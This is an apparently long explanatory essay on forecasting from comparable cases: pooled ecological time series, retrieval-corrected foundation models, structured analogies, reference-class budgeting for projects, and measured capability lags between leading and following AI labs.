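A new lab has hardly any past of its own to search. Ecologists face the same problem with fish. *Extending Nonlinear Analysis to Short Ecological Time Series* (Hsieh, Anderson and Sugihara, 2008) dealt with it by pooling data from several species. It used annual counts of fish larvae off California from 1951 to 2002, with a long gap in the middle, for 23 coastal species or groups of species. Each series had roughly 35 usable years, barely enough to analyse alone.

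To pool the series, Hsieh and colleagues replaced each year's count with its change from the year before and rescaled the changes, so that a common fish and a rare one became comparable. They joined the series end to end, used the previous five values as features, and discarded any case that straddled a join. To make a forecast, they fitted a regression to the pooled cases, with larger weights on those nearer the target, much like the distance weights in the example of the four labs.

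| Method | Correlation between forecast and outcome |
|---|---|
| Regression on each species alone | −0.045 |
| Distance-weighted regression on each species alone | 0.099 |
| Regression on all 23 pooled | 0.543 |
| Distance-weighted regression on all 23 pooled | 0.603 |

Nearly all the improvement came from pooling, and giving nearer cases more weight added only 0.06. At the best setting, a case at the average distance still had more than half the weight of a perfect match. A forecaster with short histories from many labs might therefore gain more from running one regression across all of them than from searching for the two or three most similar labs.

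Pooling helps only if the series follow the same rules. When Hsieh and colleagues added open-ocean species to the coastal ones, the correlation in one of their tests fell from 0.666 to 0.587, despite the larger library. They also simulated 15 series from one random process and 15 noisy waves, none of which should have benefited from matching. In the combined library, giving nearer cases more weight seemed to improve the forecasts, but only because it separated the two kinds of series. When they forecast one kind using only the other, the correlation was −0.094.

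Their remedy is to group the series by how well they predict one another, then use one group as the library to forecast the other. For AI, this would mean forecasting open-weight labs from the histories of closed labs alone, or the reverse. If such forecasts fail, the two kinds of lab don't belong in the same library, even if the combined results look good.

The fish results probably overstate how well the method forecasts the future. The library held the full records of some species, and the method was tested on other species over the same decades. A forecast for one species in 1960 could therefore use another species' data from 1961. The high correlation is good evidence that the species respond alike, but a forecaster predicting next year would not have next year's data for any species.

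Business forecasters borrow across series on a much larger scale. *Déjà vu* (Kang, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2021) used tens of thousands of yearly, quarterly and monthly series from the M4 competition, a public contest among forecasting methods, to forecast series from two earlier M competitions. The method removed seasonal patterns, put the series on a common scale, found the M4 series closest in shape to each target, and combined what came next in them. The forecasts were competitive with those of standard statistical methods. This approach is useful mainly for short series, which contain too few repeated patterns to be matched against their own past.

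New products have no sales history, so *Leveraging Comparables for New Product Sales Forecasting* (Baardman, Levin and colleagues, 2018) matched them to earlier launches by their characteristics. The method sorts past products into groups and fits a sales model to each group at the same time, so products count as comparable if one model can predict sales for all of them. On data from a consumer goods manufacturer, its percentage errors were 20% to 60% lower than those of several widely used methods. Few frontier AI labs have ever been launched, so there are fewer past cases to match than for a large manufacturer with many similar products.

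Baseball suits matching unusually well because it has detailed records of thousands of careers under rules that seldom change. The PECOTA system, which Nate Silver developed in 2003, compares a player with earlier players at the same age, using features such as batting record, height, weight and position. It uses what those players did next to produce a range of forecasts, from a breakout to a collapse. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Silver checked PECOTA's 2006 list of the 100 best young prospects against one from the magazine *Baseball America*, which used scouts' judgements as well as statistics. By 2011 the players on PECOTA's list had produced 546 wins for their teams, and those on the magazine's list had produced 630. The scouts evidently knew something that the recorded features left out. Outsiders who compare AI labs on published scores may have the same disadvantage against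 people who know the research staff.

### Correcting another forecast with analogues

Current research often uses analogues to adjust a forecast from another model. Time-series foundation models, such as TimesFM and Chronos, train on many kinds of data and can then forecast series they have never seen. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, add a library to such a model without changing the model itself. For each forecast, a neural network summarises the latest 512 values as a list of numbers, and the program retrieves the 20 past stretches of the same series with the closest summaries. A second, small network decides how much each retrieved case should count. The weighted average of their successors becomes a reference, and the correction is

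new forecast = model's forecast + g × (reference − model's forecast).

The network also sets g, which can be at most 0.5, so the analogues never outweigh the model. In the invented example, the target lab's own trend gave 4.5 and its two neighbours gave 6.5. With g at 0.5 the corrected forecast would be 5.5, and with g at 0.1 it would be 4.7.

ECHO combines this correction with another, learned from the model's own recent errors. Zhang and colleagues tested it with five foundation models on nine data sets covering electricity, solar power, traffic, weather and exchange rates, holding out the most recent data in each set for scoring. Mean squared error 64 steps ahead fell in all 45 combinations of model and data set, by an average of 9.26%. The average reduction ranged from 5.55% for the most accurate model to 14.43% for the least accurate.

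The analogues account for only part of this. When Zhang and colleagues tested the analogue correction alone with TimesFM, it reduced the error by about 3% to 5% on the four groups of data they reported. Correcting the model's forecast with the retrieved cases worked better than predicting from those cases directly.

Automatic matching can worsen forecasts of exchange rates, which have no daily cycle and often move differently after similar histories. A version of TS-RAG, another retrieval method, raised TimesFM's error on exchange rates by about a quarter, from 0.059 to 0.074. ECHO's analogue correction slightly lowered TimesFM's original error, to 0.056. Searching for analogues is less risky when a method can ignore uninformative ones.

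Matching sometimes worked with a small library in these tests. About a year of forecasts was enough for wind at one station, but more than 60 years were too few for El Niño, where the forecasts reached months ahead and each year added only one winter. As the distance formula implies, the number of independent cases must be large relative to the number of features. Short horizons help, though influenza forecasts held up for ten weeks because the library contained whole epidemics. Stable rules seem to be the most important condition. The weather model, yearly influenza epidemics and baseball each produced many cases under rules that changed little or not at all. AI labs offer few independent cases and their methods keep changing, so on present evidence results will probably be closer to those for El Niño than to those for wind. This favours short horizons and small corrections to a trend.

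### When neighbours agree

Forecasters would like to know which forecasts to trust before the outcome arrives, and the spread among the neighbours' successors is the obvious guide. Suppose each outcome is the sum of a predictable part, which depends on the case's features, and a chance part with variance σ². For k neighbours, approximately,

spread² = (variance of the neighbours' predictable parts) + σ²

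expected error² = (target's predictable part − neighbours' average predictable part)² + σ²(1 + 1/k).

If the neighbours are all very close to the target, their predictable parts are almost the same as the target's, so the first term on each line disappears and the spread is a good estimate of the likely error. Otherwise the spread can be too wide or too narrow.

When the library of past cases is small, the spread of outcomes among the analogues is often too wide. Platzer and Chapron (2025), in *The Effects of Unresolved Scales on Analogue Forecasting Ensembles*, studied this in a simple chaotic model of the atmosphere with random disturbances added. They restarted the simulation many times from exactly the target's state, with different disturbances, to get the true spread of outcomes. They then compared it with the spread from 50 analogues, drawn from libraries of 700 to 700,000 independent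 cases. For a forecast about one day ahead, about 1,000 cases (equivalent to 20 years of weather) were typically enough to get the average right, but getting the spread right took about 6,000 (120 years). With fewer cases, differences among the analogues' starting points made the outcomes look less certain than they were.

Using fewer neighbours hardly helps when the dimension is high. In 15 dimensions, cutting the number of neighbours from 50 to 5 brings the farthest one only 14% closer. In this model, the problem fades at horizons of about four days or more, because random disturbances then cause most of the spread.

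For an unusual target, the neighbours' spread can instead be too narrow. Platzer and Chapron found that in sparsely visited regions the neighbours' average leans towards the average of the whole system. The neighbours may agree closely there and still all be wrong. Suppose a lab's next gain equals its last one, apart from chance. The leading lab has just gained 9 points, and its three nearest neighbours gained 4, 5 and 6. The neighbours' next gains will average about 5, with a standard deviation of about 1, but the leader will gain about 9, so a forecast of 5 will miss by about 4. Shared shocks also make the spread too narrow. If the neighbours all went through the same chip glut, their outcomes will be alike for a reason that may not apply to the target.

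With very few cases, agreement may also be a coincidence. Labs A and B, the two neighbours in the invented example, gained 7 and 6 points, while the other two labs gained 2 and 5. Two of the six possible pairs among the four labs have outcomes within a point of each other, so a randomly chosen pair would agree that closely one time in three. It therefore helps to compare the neighbours' spread with that of the whole library. If the two are nearly equal, as in the El Niño search, matching has added little information. The gap between them deserves much weight only if it is large and based on more than a handful of neighbours.

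The best evidence comes from checking whether past forecasts with a wide spread had larger errors. Delle Monache and colleagues had enough forecasts to do this and found that the analogue ensemble captured how the errors changed with the weather. ECHO learns the connection between spread and error from 50,000 training examples. The network that sets g uses the disagreement among the retrieved cases and their distances from the target and from the model's own forecast. Landsberg and colleagues found that their forecasts were more skilful relative to the seasonal average when they predicted unusual temperatures, which gives forecasters another useful sign they can see in advance.

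Platzer and Chapron's suggestion of leave-one-out testing is the most practical for AI labs. The forecaster removes one lab from the library, forecasts it from the others, records the spread and the error, and repeats this for every lab. With 30 labs, the correlation between spread and error would have to exceed about 0.36 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, even if the labs were independent, so the test could miss a weaker but real link.

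## Tests in which people choose the comparable cases

A computer can match cases only on the features in its library, whereas people can recall unrecorded cases and weigh differences that no data set contains. But people often stop searching once they find a case that supports what they already think. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, it relied on a single comparable site, Milford Haven in Wales. Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show whether it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of oil. Green and Armstrong recount the case in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004) and propose a more disciplined way for experts to use the cases they remember.

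### Experts who list their own analogues

In their structured analogies method, an administrator writes a short, neutral description of the target and sends it to at least five experts. Each expert lists as many analogues as possible, notes how each resembles the target and differs from it, and rates the similarity from 0 to 10. The expert also matches what happened in each analogue to one of the possible outcomes for the target. The administrator then uses a fixed rule to turn these answers into a forecast.

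Green and Armstrong's rule was to use the outcome of the highest-rated analogue as the forecast. One expert, asked about a hostile bid for a telephone company, listed a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of facilities (3). The bank takeover had gone through at about the original offer price, so the forecast was that the telephone company bid would too.

They tested the method on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, including a nurses' pay dispute, a threat to bomb a neighbouring country's dam and a possible strike by professional athletes. Each had three to six possible outcomes.

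| Source of the forecast | Number of forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | – | 28% |
| Experts using unaided judgement | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 97 | 46% |
| Experts with one analogue | 53 | 38% |
| Experts with two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Experts with two or more and direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

Structured analogies were more accurate than unaided expert judgment in seven of the eight conflicts. Accuracy rose from 50% to 92% for the dam dispute but fell from 73% to 57% for the nurses' dispute. Unaided experts were a weak benchmark. On the same conflicts, undergraduates got 29% right, according to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* (2007), and experts who were confident in their forecasts were right less often than those who were not.

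The comparison between 46% and 32% probably overstates the method's benefit. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two groups at random. They also counted experts who tried to think of analogues but couldn't as unaided forecasters, and these experts made 44 of the 106 unaided forecasts. Moving those 44 back, using the published results for each conflict, gives an accuracy of about 42% for everyone asked to use analogues. In the six conflicts that also had experts who were never asked for analogues, accuracy was about 43% with the request and 32% without it, so a gap of about 11 points remains.

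The 60% figure is harder still to credit to the method, because it describes people who already had several relevant cases in mind and had direct experience of the closest one. Someone who has settled three nurses' disputes may forecast a fourth quite well without the method. General seniority does not explain the result, since experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than the rest, but specific knowledge or extra effort might. A fair test would find experts with this kind of experience and then randomly choose which of them use the method. There were also only 23 such forecasts, about three per conflict, and a sample of that size is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The result is still useful for choosing whom to consult, because an administrator can see how many analogues an expert offers, and how well the expert knows them,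 before the outcome is known.

The fixed rule seems to have helped. After listing their analogues, the experts made their own forecasts, which were right 42% of the time. In 22 cases, an expert's forecast contradicted the expert's own analogues. Those forecasts were right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time. Green and Armstrong also tried four rules that used every analogue instead of only the closest, and these were right 39% or 40% of the time. With only eight conflicts to forecast, a gap of six points is weak evidence about which rule is better.

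### Weaker results in later experiments

Before this experiment there was little evidence either way. Green and Armstrong found a 1993 marketing study in which forecasts based on similar past sales promotions were no more accurate than an expert buyer's. They also found a 1994 experiment in which 123 people estimated when they would finish a computer assignment. Those who recalled similar assignments, and especially those who described how those assignments related to the new one, were less optimistic, and about twice as many of them finished by the time they had predicted.

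Later tests of structured analogies mostly used a looser version in which the experts list and rate analogues but make the final forecast themselves. Given the 22 contradictory forecasts, that change may have reduced accuracy somewhat. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) used this version in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, with 55 experts and two government schemes in a European Union country. One scheme gave students up to €400 towards a laptop, and the other trained parents in internet safety. The experts answered five questions, such as what share of eligible students would buy a laptop.

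The 20 experts who listed analogues had an average error of 87%, which was 8.4% lower than the 95% for the 20 who used unaided judgement. They did worse on two of the five questions. The overall gain also depends on one question, about how many weeks it would take half the eligible students to join. If that question is excluded, the average error is 72% with analogues and 65% with unaided judgement. The experts who listed analogues were also no better at judging their own uncertainty. Ranges that should have contained the outcome 90% of the time contained it 36% of the time with analogues and 38% with unaided judgement.

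Part of the trouble was that the experts thought of few analogues, on average fewer than one each per scheme. Nikolopoulos and colleagues cite *Providing support for the use of analogies in demand forecasting tasks* (Fildes, Lee and colleagues, 2007) for the point that forecasters often cannot recall similar cases, and the ones they do recall may be unusual or inappropriate.

Working in groups reduced error more. Ten other experts used the Delphi method, in which people forecast anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Their error was 27% lower than that of unaided judgement, although nobody had asked them for analogues. Five more experts met over dinner, pooled three or four analogues per scheme and agreed on a forecast. Their error was 54.4% lower than the unaided error. But all five had high expertise, and before the discussion their individual errors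 were already about 30% smaller than those of the 20 experts who had worked alone with analogues.

Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami (2022), in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, gave business students a disguised description of a real space mission and asked what share of its five objectives it would achieve. With five possible answers, guessing would be right 20% of the time. Accuracy was 22.6% for unaided judgement, 27.3% with analogues and 57% for discussion groups.

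The difference between these percentages is small. Twelve of the 53 students were right unaided, and about 12 of the 45 who took part in the round with analogues were right. The same people did the tasks in sequence over about a week, first with five minutes, then with 15, and finally in a long group session with internet access. The groups' better results could therefore come from practice, time or extra information as well as from shared analogues, and there were only seven or eight groups.

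*Superforecasting reality check* (Katsagounos, Thomakos and colleagues, 2020) reports that training in structured analogies improved forecasts. Overall, though, the experiments only modestly support asking experts working alone to list analogues. They give stronger support for pooling cases in a group, but neither experiment with discussion groups isolated the effect of pooling. In the test on government schemes, the group had more expertise than the other experts. In the space-mission test, the students had more practice, time and information by the time they worked in groups.

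### Many cases, weighted by similarity

Without guidance, people use very few comparable cases. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* reports that the head of a film studio, when asked how many earlier films usually went into a revenue forecast, said one, and two at most. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) tested whether using more cases improves forecasts.

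Their first test involved private-equity investors, who buy stakes in companies to sell at a profit. Forecasts based on a reference class of past deals performed better than those based on a few deals the investor knew well. McKinsey Quarterly describes a group of investors who first forecast the return on a current deal from its own details. Their median forecast was about 50%. They then listed comparable deals and found that this median was more than double the return on the most similar ones. The deal was still in progress, so the exercise could not show which forecast was right.

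The second test, on film revenues, did score forecasts against outcomes. Lovallo and colleagues took a reference class of earlier films and gave more weight to those that people judged more similar to the target. If sᵢ is the similarity rating of case i and yᵢ its outcome, the forecast is

(s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + sₙyₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ).

In the invented example, suppose an expert gives Labs A and B a similarity of 8 each and Labs C and D a similarity of 2 each. The four labs' later gains were 7, 6, 2 and 5, so the forecast is the weighted average, 118/20, or 5.9. This is between the 5.0 from equal weights and the 6.5 from the two closest labs. Automatic distance weighting uses the same formula, but here a person chooses the weights.

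This method beat regression models at forecasting film revenue. It suits films because there are many of them and their revenues can be averaged. Averaging is much harder for a conflict expert with two analogues, one that ended in a strike and one that ended in a settlement.

### Turning past overruns into a budget

Planners of large projects use reference classes more than almost anyone else, and their habit of looking at a plan in isolation has led to expensive mistakes. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once asked a team writing a school curriculum how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked one member, who had long experience of such work, how similar teams had fared. The member recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The project ended up taking eight years. Kahneman and Amos Tversky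 called an estimate built from the details of the plan the inside view, and one that starts from what happened to similar projects the outside view.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned the outside view into a procedure for setting budgets. The planner collects a class of completed projects and works out each one's cost overrun:

overrun = (actual cost − estimated cost) / estimated cost.

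Next, the planner sorts the overruns and decides what risk of exceeding the budget is acceptable. The uplift is the percentage that would have covered all but that share of past projects. The budget is then

estimate × (1 + uplift).

Suppose ten past projects had cost overruns of −10%, 0%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 25%, 40%, 45%, 60% and 100%. Adding 20% to the original estimate would have been enough for five of them, so a planner who accepts a 50% risk of overrunning the budget would turn an estimate of £100 million into a budget of £120 million. For a 20% risk, the budget has to cover overruns as large as those of eight of the ten projects, so the planner adds 45% and budgets £145 million. The new project's design affects the budget only through the original estimate and the choice of comparable projects.

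*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes the first practical use of the method, for Edinburgh's Tram Line 2. The promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million and added an ordinary contingency of about 25%, for a total of £320 million. Based on past rail projects, limiting the risk of overrun to 50% required adding 40% to the base cost, for a budget of about £357 million. Limiting the risk to 20% required adding 57%, for a budget of about £400 million.

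The tram line that opened in 2014 cost £776 million. It combined parts of two planned lines, and its cost includes a decade of inflation, so the figures are not strictly comparable. *Flyvbjerg advises Edinburgh on costing tram line extension* (Forster, 2019) reports that the overrun forced the council to end the line early, in the city centre, and the council later expected the missing 4.6 kilometres to cost £207.3 million. The adjustment based on the reference class was in the right direction but far too small. One project cannot refute a method in which one budget in five should be exceeded. But a budget with a 20% risk of overrun doesn't show how large an overrun would be, so a forecaster should also look at the worst cases in the class.

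### Whether uplifts reduce error

Britain made reference class forecasting compulsory for large public projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compares cost overruns before and after the change. An earlier government study had found an average overrun of 38% in 50 large public projects. Park found an average of 5% in 39 transport projects approved after the change.

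Higher budgets alone could produce most of that fall. If the average overrun is o and planners add an uplift u to every estimate, the new average overrun is

(1 + o)/(1 + u) − 1,

even if every project costs exactly as much as before. With o at 38%, an uplift of about 31% brings the average down to 5%. This is a real improvement in the forecast, since the budget is now closer to the actual cost on average. But any method that added 31% would have done as well, whatever cases it used.

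The uplifts were much less useful for predicting which projects would go wrong. The British results ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, with a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points. A single uplift changes every forecast in a class by the same proportion, so it doesn't help distinguish well-run projects from troubled ones. Similarly, a reference class for AI could correct a general tendency to expect milestones too soon without showing which lab will reach them first.

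Park also compared the British projects with 68 in the United States, where planners used computer simulations of cost risks. The American budgets were meant to be enough for 70% of projects but were enough for 53%. The British budgets were meant to be enough for 50% and were enough for 62%, though with 39 projects that difference could be chance. After Park adjusted the British budgets to the American 70% target, the British projects came in 4.7% under budget on average and the American ones 7.7% over.

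This is better evidence than the change over time, because the earlier British study covered other kinds of public project and its records no longer exist. Both comparisons still have gaps. Park counted only completed projects, and a forecaster who does the same will miss failures like the 40% of curriculum teams that gave up. Park also counted only cost increases after the full design was ready, although much of the increase usually happens earlier.

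Other tests are more mixed. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 papers and found generally positive results with some clear exceptions. In one study of 420 public buildings in Turkey, reference class forecasting gave the best cost forecasts before design, but regression and a related method did better once detailed estimates were available. The advantage of using past cases seems to shrink as planners learn more about their own project. For road projects in Iceland, existing forecasts were good enough that the method offered little. In a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, higher cost forecasts would have stopped some bad projects but also some worthwhile ones, and would not have improved the overall economic return.

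Cantarelli and colleagues also describe a disagreement about why overruns happen. Flyvbjerg attributes them mainly to optimism and to promoters who deliberately understate costs. Critics such as Peter Love stress complexity, changes of plan and honest error, and point out that some estimators are too pessimistic. The cause matters to forecasters because it affects how long a correction stays accurate. If promoters learn that officials will add 40%, they may lower their estimates to compensate, and managers with a larger budget may spend the extra money. Either response changes how estimates relate to costs, so past overruns no longer give the right uplift.

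### The reference class problem

Every uplift depends on which projects the planner counts as similar, and any target belongs to many classes. An underground light rail line, for example, is a rail project, a light rail project and a tunnelling project, and the average overrun may differ in each class. Counting outcomes within a class gives the average for that class but doesn't show which class's average applies to the target, which is known as the reference class problem.

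If a forecaster uses only cases that belong to every relevant class, each extra condition leaves fewer of them. As with nearest neighbours, the matches are closer but their average is noisier. The forecaster can estimate the noise from the data. Measuring the mismatch between the class and the target, however, would require the target's expected outcome, which is what the forecaster is trying to find out, so the choice of how many conditions to apply always rests partly on judgement. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 52 projects in which matching on more properties made the forecasts more accurate but less reliable, because fewer projects remained in each class.

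An invented set of eight rail projects shows how much the choice can matter. Four are light rail, with overruns of 10%, 15%, 20% and 60%, and only the last is mostly underground. Four are metros, with overruns of 25%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and all but the first are mostly underground. The target is an underground light rail line with an estimated cost of $1 billion. The planner accepts a 50% risk, so the uplift is the median overrun.

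| Reference class | Number of projects | Uplift | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rail projects | 8 | 37.5% | $1.375 billion |
| Light rail | 4 | 17.5% | $1.175 billion |
| Mostly underground | 4 | 65% | $1.65 billion |
| Underground light rail | 1 | 60% | $1.6 billion |

All four classes are defensible, and the budgets differ by up to $475 million. The argument for the underground class is that tunnelling seems to cause the overruns, but the method was supposed to make claims about causes unnecessary.

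The choice of comparable cases also affects forecasts for real projects. *Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define “Similar”* (2026), a post on ProjectManagement.com, describes a study of US mass transit projects. Planners normally group these under official labels such as "light rail" and "metro". The study instead used a clustering program to group them by track length, number of stations, share of track underground and rolling stock, without using data on costs or delays. The new groups had different distributions of overruns, which changed the uplifts (the allowances added to estimates to cover overruns), even though the projects were the same.

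A forecaster who thinks AI progress sped up around 2024 has to choose between using all labs since 2015 as comparable cases and using only those since 2024. The larger class has more cases, but many come from a slower period. Labs since 2024 may match the present pace better, but few have completed histories. People who forecast advanced AI disagree even more widely about whether to compare it with other software, earlier general-purpose technologies or something rarer.

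### Choosing cases to suit a conclusion

The freedom to choose cases helps anyone who wants a particular answer. In the invented example of the four labs, an advocate who may pick any two can forecast a gain of 6.5 points a quarter from Labs A and B, or 3.5 from Labs C and D. A milestone 13 points away would take two quarters at the first rate and 3.7 at the second. Both forecasts would use real past cases and correct arithmetic. With more cases to choose from, an advocate can more easily find a few that agree with one another, and readers may take that agreement as a reason to trust the forecast.

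The advocate can also insist on a reference class and dismiss every objection to it as the inside view. The online essay *The Outside View's Domain* parodies this in a dialogue. Plato argues that life must follow death because waking follows sleep. When the other character objects that sleep and death are different things, Plato replies that research has shown the outside view to be more accurate.

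Even a fixed procedure leaves room for bias. Green and Armstrong later applied structured analogies to public alarm about global warming. They asked experts with different viewpoints to suggest similar earlier alarms, screened the suggestions against written criteria, coded each case's features and applied a rule chosen in advance. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Andrew Gelman examined two of their 26 cases. Green and Armstrong had coded the warnings about radon gas in homes as wrong in direction, which would mean that radon prevents cancer. Gelman, who had worked on radon, considered this a minority view at best. They coded the fear that power lines cause cancer the same way, but Gelman thought "no effect" was correct.

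Gelman also doubted that either risk belonged in the class, because both had clear limits, unlike the harm people feared from climate change. A reader commenting on the post noticed that none of the 26 warnings had been coded as accurate. Even if the rule for turning cases into a forecast was fixed, the choice and coding of the cases had largely determined the result before anyone applied the rule.

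### Safeguards

Writing down the selection rule before looking at outcomes prevents the simplest kind of cherry-picking. The rule should cover which cases qualify, what counts as each outcome and how to turn the cases into a forecast. The best evidence for setting that last step in advance is Green and Armstrong's result that forecasts made by a preset rule were more accurate than those of experts who departed from their own analogues. The evidence for choosing cases in advance is mostly indirect, because none of these experiments randomly assigned some forecasters to fix their selection beforehand and others to choose freely.

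It also helps if the people who choose the cases don't know how they ended. The transit study did something similar by leaving costs and delays out of its clustering. Green and Armstrong disguised most of their conflicts and threw out eight responses from experts who recognised one. This is harder with AI, because anyone qualified to judge which labs are similar probably knows how they fared. A second person can at least code the outcomes independently, which would probably have exposed the disagreement about radon.

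Drawing cases from several people makes a forecast depend less on one person's memory. Experts who listed two or more analogues did better than those who listed one, and the best results in the later experiments came from groups that pooled their cases. Neither result isolates the effect of extra cases, because the experts who listed more analogues were different people from those who listed one, and the groups had either more expertise or more time and practice. Green and Armstrong advise consulting experts with opposing biases when neutral ones are unavailable. Their climate study shows that this isn't enough if one side then screens and codes the suggestions.

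Planners can test whether the cases in a class are similar before they use it. The British Department for Transport grouped its schemes so that the risk of overrun within each group was statistically similar, and *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* later revised the groups using further statistical tests and a comparison of British and foreign projects. Such tests can show that two groups have had different overruns, but they often miss a real difference when there are only a few cases. They also cannot show that a new project will behave like the old ones.

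Because no test settles the choice, forecasters should report results for several reasonable classes. The post on transit projects recommends this, along with a written justification of each grouping, and its own uplifts shift with the class used, which is evidence that a single class can mislead. For an AI milestone, a forecaster might list every lab whose best model had passed a given ECI score, then give one date based on all of these labs, another based on those that passed it since 2024, and a third based on those that release open-weight models. The choice of class matters little if the dates are close together, but if they are years apart, a range that covers only the spread within one class is too narrow.

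## Measured lags between leading AI labs and those that follow

A forecaster who uses a leading lab's past to predict a trailing lab's progress needs to know the lag, which is how long after the leader the follower reaches the same level of capability. Most published measurements compare closed models, which usually lead, with open-weight models, which usually follow. Recent estimates for the best open-weight models range from under two months to about ten, and much of that variation comes from how analysts define and measure the lag.

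### Starting and stopping the clock

The basic method measures the time between the first closed model passing a given score on a benchmark and the first open-weight model passing it. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem step by step before answering), which set new highs on several benchmarks. The open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 passed several of the same scores on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months for each.

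Scores rise in jumps, and a follower's model seldom matches a leader's earlier score exactly. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In Epoch AI's data, that score is between those of OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, released on 7 August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released on 18 November 2025). Its lag is 8.4 months measured from GPT-5's release and 5.0 months measured from Gemini 3 Pro's. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), gives both ends of such a range, along with a figure from smooth trend lines fitted to many models. Trend lines depend less on the timing of any one release, but they can hide a sudden change.

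The measured lag also depends on how close a score must be to count as a match. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 in November 2025, 0.1 points below GPT-5, a gap far smaller than the margin of error on either score. If a statistical tie counts as catching up, Anthropic's lag was 3.6 months. If the score must be at least as high as GPT-5's, the lag was 6.0 months, ending with Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026.

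### Looking back and looking forward

The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Suppose the leader is G points ahead and both improve steadily, the leader by g_L points a year and the follower by g_F. Then

backward-looking lag = G / g_L

forward-looking lag = G / g_F.

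The backward-looking lag, which is how long ago the leader had the follower's present score, equals the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present score only if both improve at the same pace. Suppose the follower is 8 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the leader gains 14 points a year, the pace Epoch AI has measured for the ECI frontier since September 2024. The backward-looking lag is then 6.9 months. A follower gaining 16 points a year would need 6.0 months to reach the leader's present score, and one gaining 10 points a year would need 9.6 months.

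The backward-looking lag can be measured from existing scores, but the forward-looking lag, usually the one people care about, has to be forecast. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had a backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier on the ECI. In the same analysis, scaling01 also projected when Chinese labs would match Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026 with an estimated ECI of 161. Moonshot's own trend gave 23 December 2026, a lag of 8.6 months, and that of its Chinese rival Z.ai gave 31 December, a lag of 8.8 months. The trend for the Chinese frontier as a whole gave March 2027, a lag of 11 months. These lags are longer because Mythos Preview was an unusually large improvement, which takes followers more time to match.

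### Lags that have not finished

Suppose three followers took 3, 4 and 5 months to match a leader, and two others are still behind after 6 and 9 months. The three completed lags average 4 months, which is too short as a typical figure because both unfinished lags are already longer than any completed one.

A lag is censored if the follower has not yet caught up. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they commonly use the Kaplan–Meier method. At each time when a follower catches up, the method calculates what share of the lags still running continued, and then multiplies these shares together.

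| Months after the leader | Lags still running just before | Followers that catch up | Estimated share still behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 × 3/4 = 0.60 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.60 × 2/3 = 0.40 |

The median lag is 5 months, the time at which the share of followers still behind first drops to half or less. The two unfinished lags are included in the count of followers that had not caught up. The mean can't be calculated because the data don't show how long the slowest followers will take, but treating both unfinished lags as if they ended today gives a lower limit of 5.4 months.

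The same table gives a forecast for a follower that is already 4 months behind. It shows that 60% of lags last beyond 4 months and 40% last beyond 5, so the chance of waiting more than another month is 0.40/0.60, or two in three. Five cases are far too few to take that number literally. The estimate also depends on unfinished lags ending in much the same pattern as the others, which is doubtful if the scores nobody has matched are the hardest to reach.

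Epoch AI's scores from May 2026 allow a similar calculation for real labs. GPT-5 reached an ECI of 150 on 7 August 2025, and each of the other labs' lags is counted from that date.

| Lab | First model to score at least 150 | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 3.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 6.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 8.0 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 8.4 |
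| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview), April 2026 | 8.4 |
| Z.ai | None by 28 May 2026 | More than 9.7 |

The five completed lags average 6.8 months, while the Kaplan–Meier median for all six labs is 8.0 months. Z.ai's best model had scored 149.9, so its unfinished lag is another result of the strict rule. The table also leaves out labs that never came near GPT-5, and including them would raise the median further.

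A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks treats unfinished lags differently. It records each lag on the date the follower catches up, which makes the latest figure comparable with earlier ones, since those also excluded unfinished lags. The figure therefore describes gaps that followers have just closed, and a capability that no open-weight model has matched for a year does not affect it until one does. For instance, when Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, it closed a gap of about ten months on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, although the model itself was less than ten months behind the frontier.

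### Published estimates

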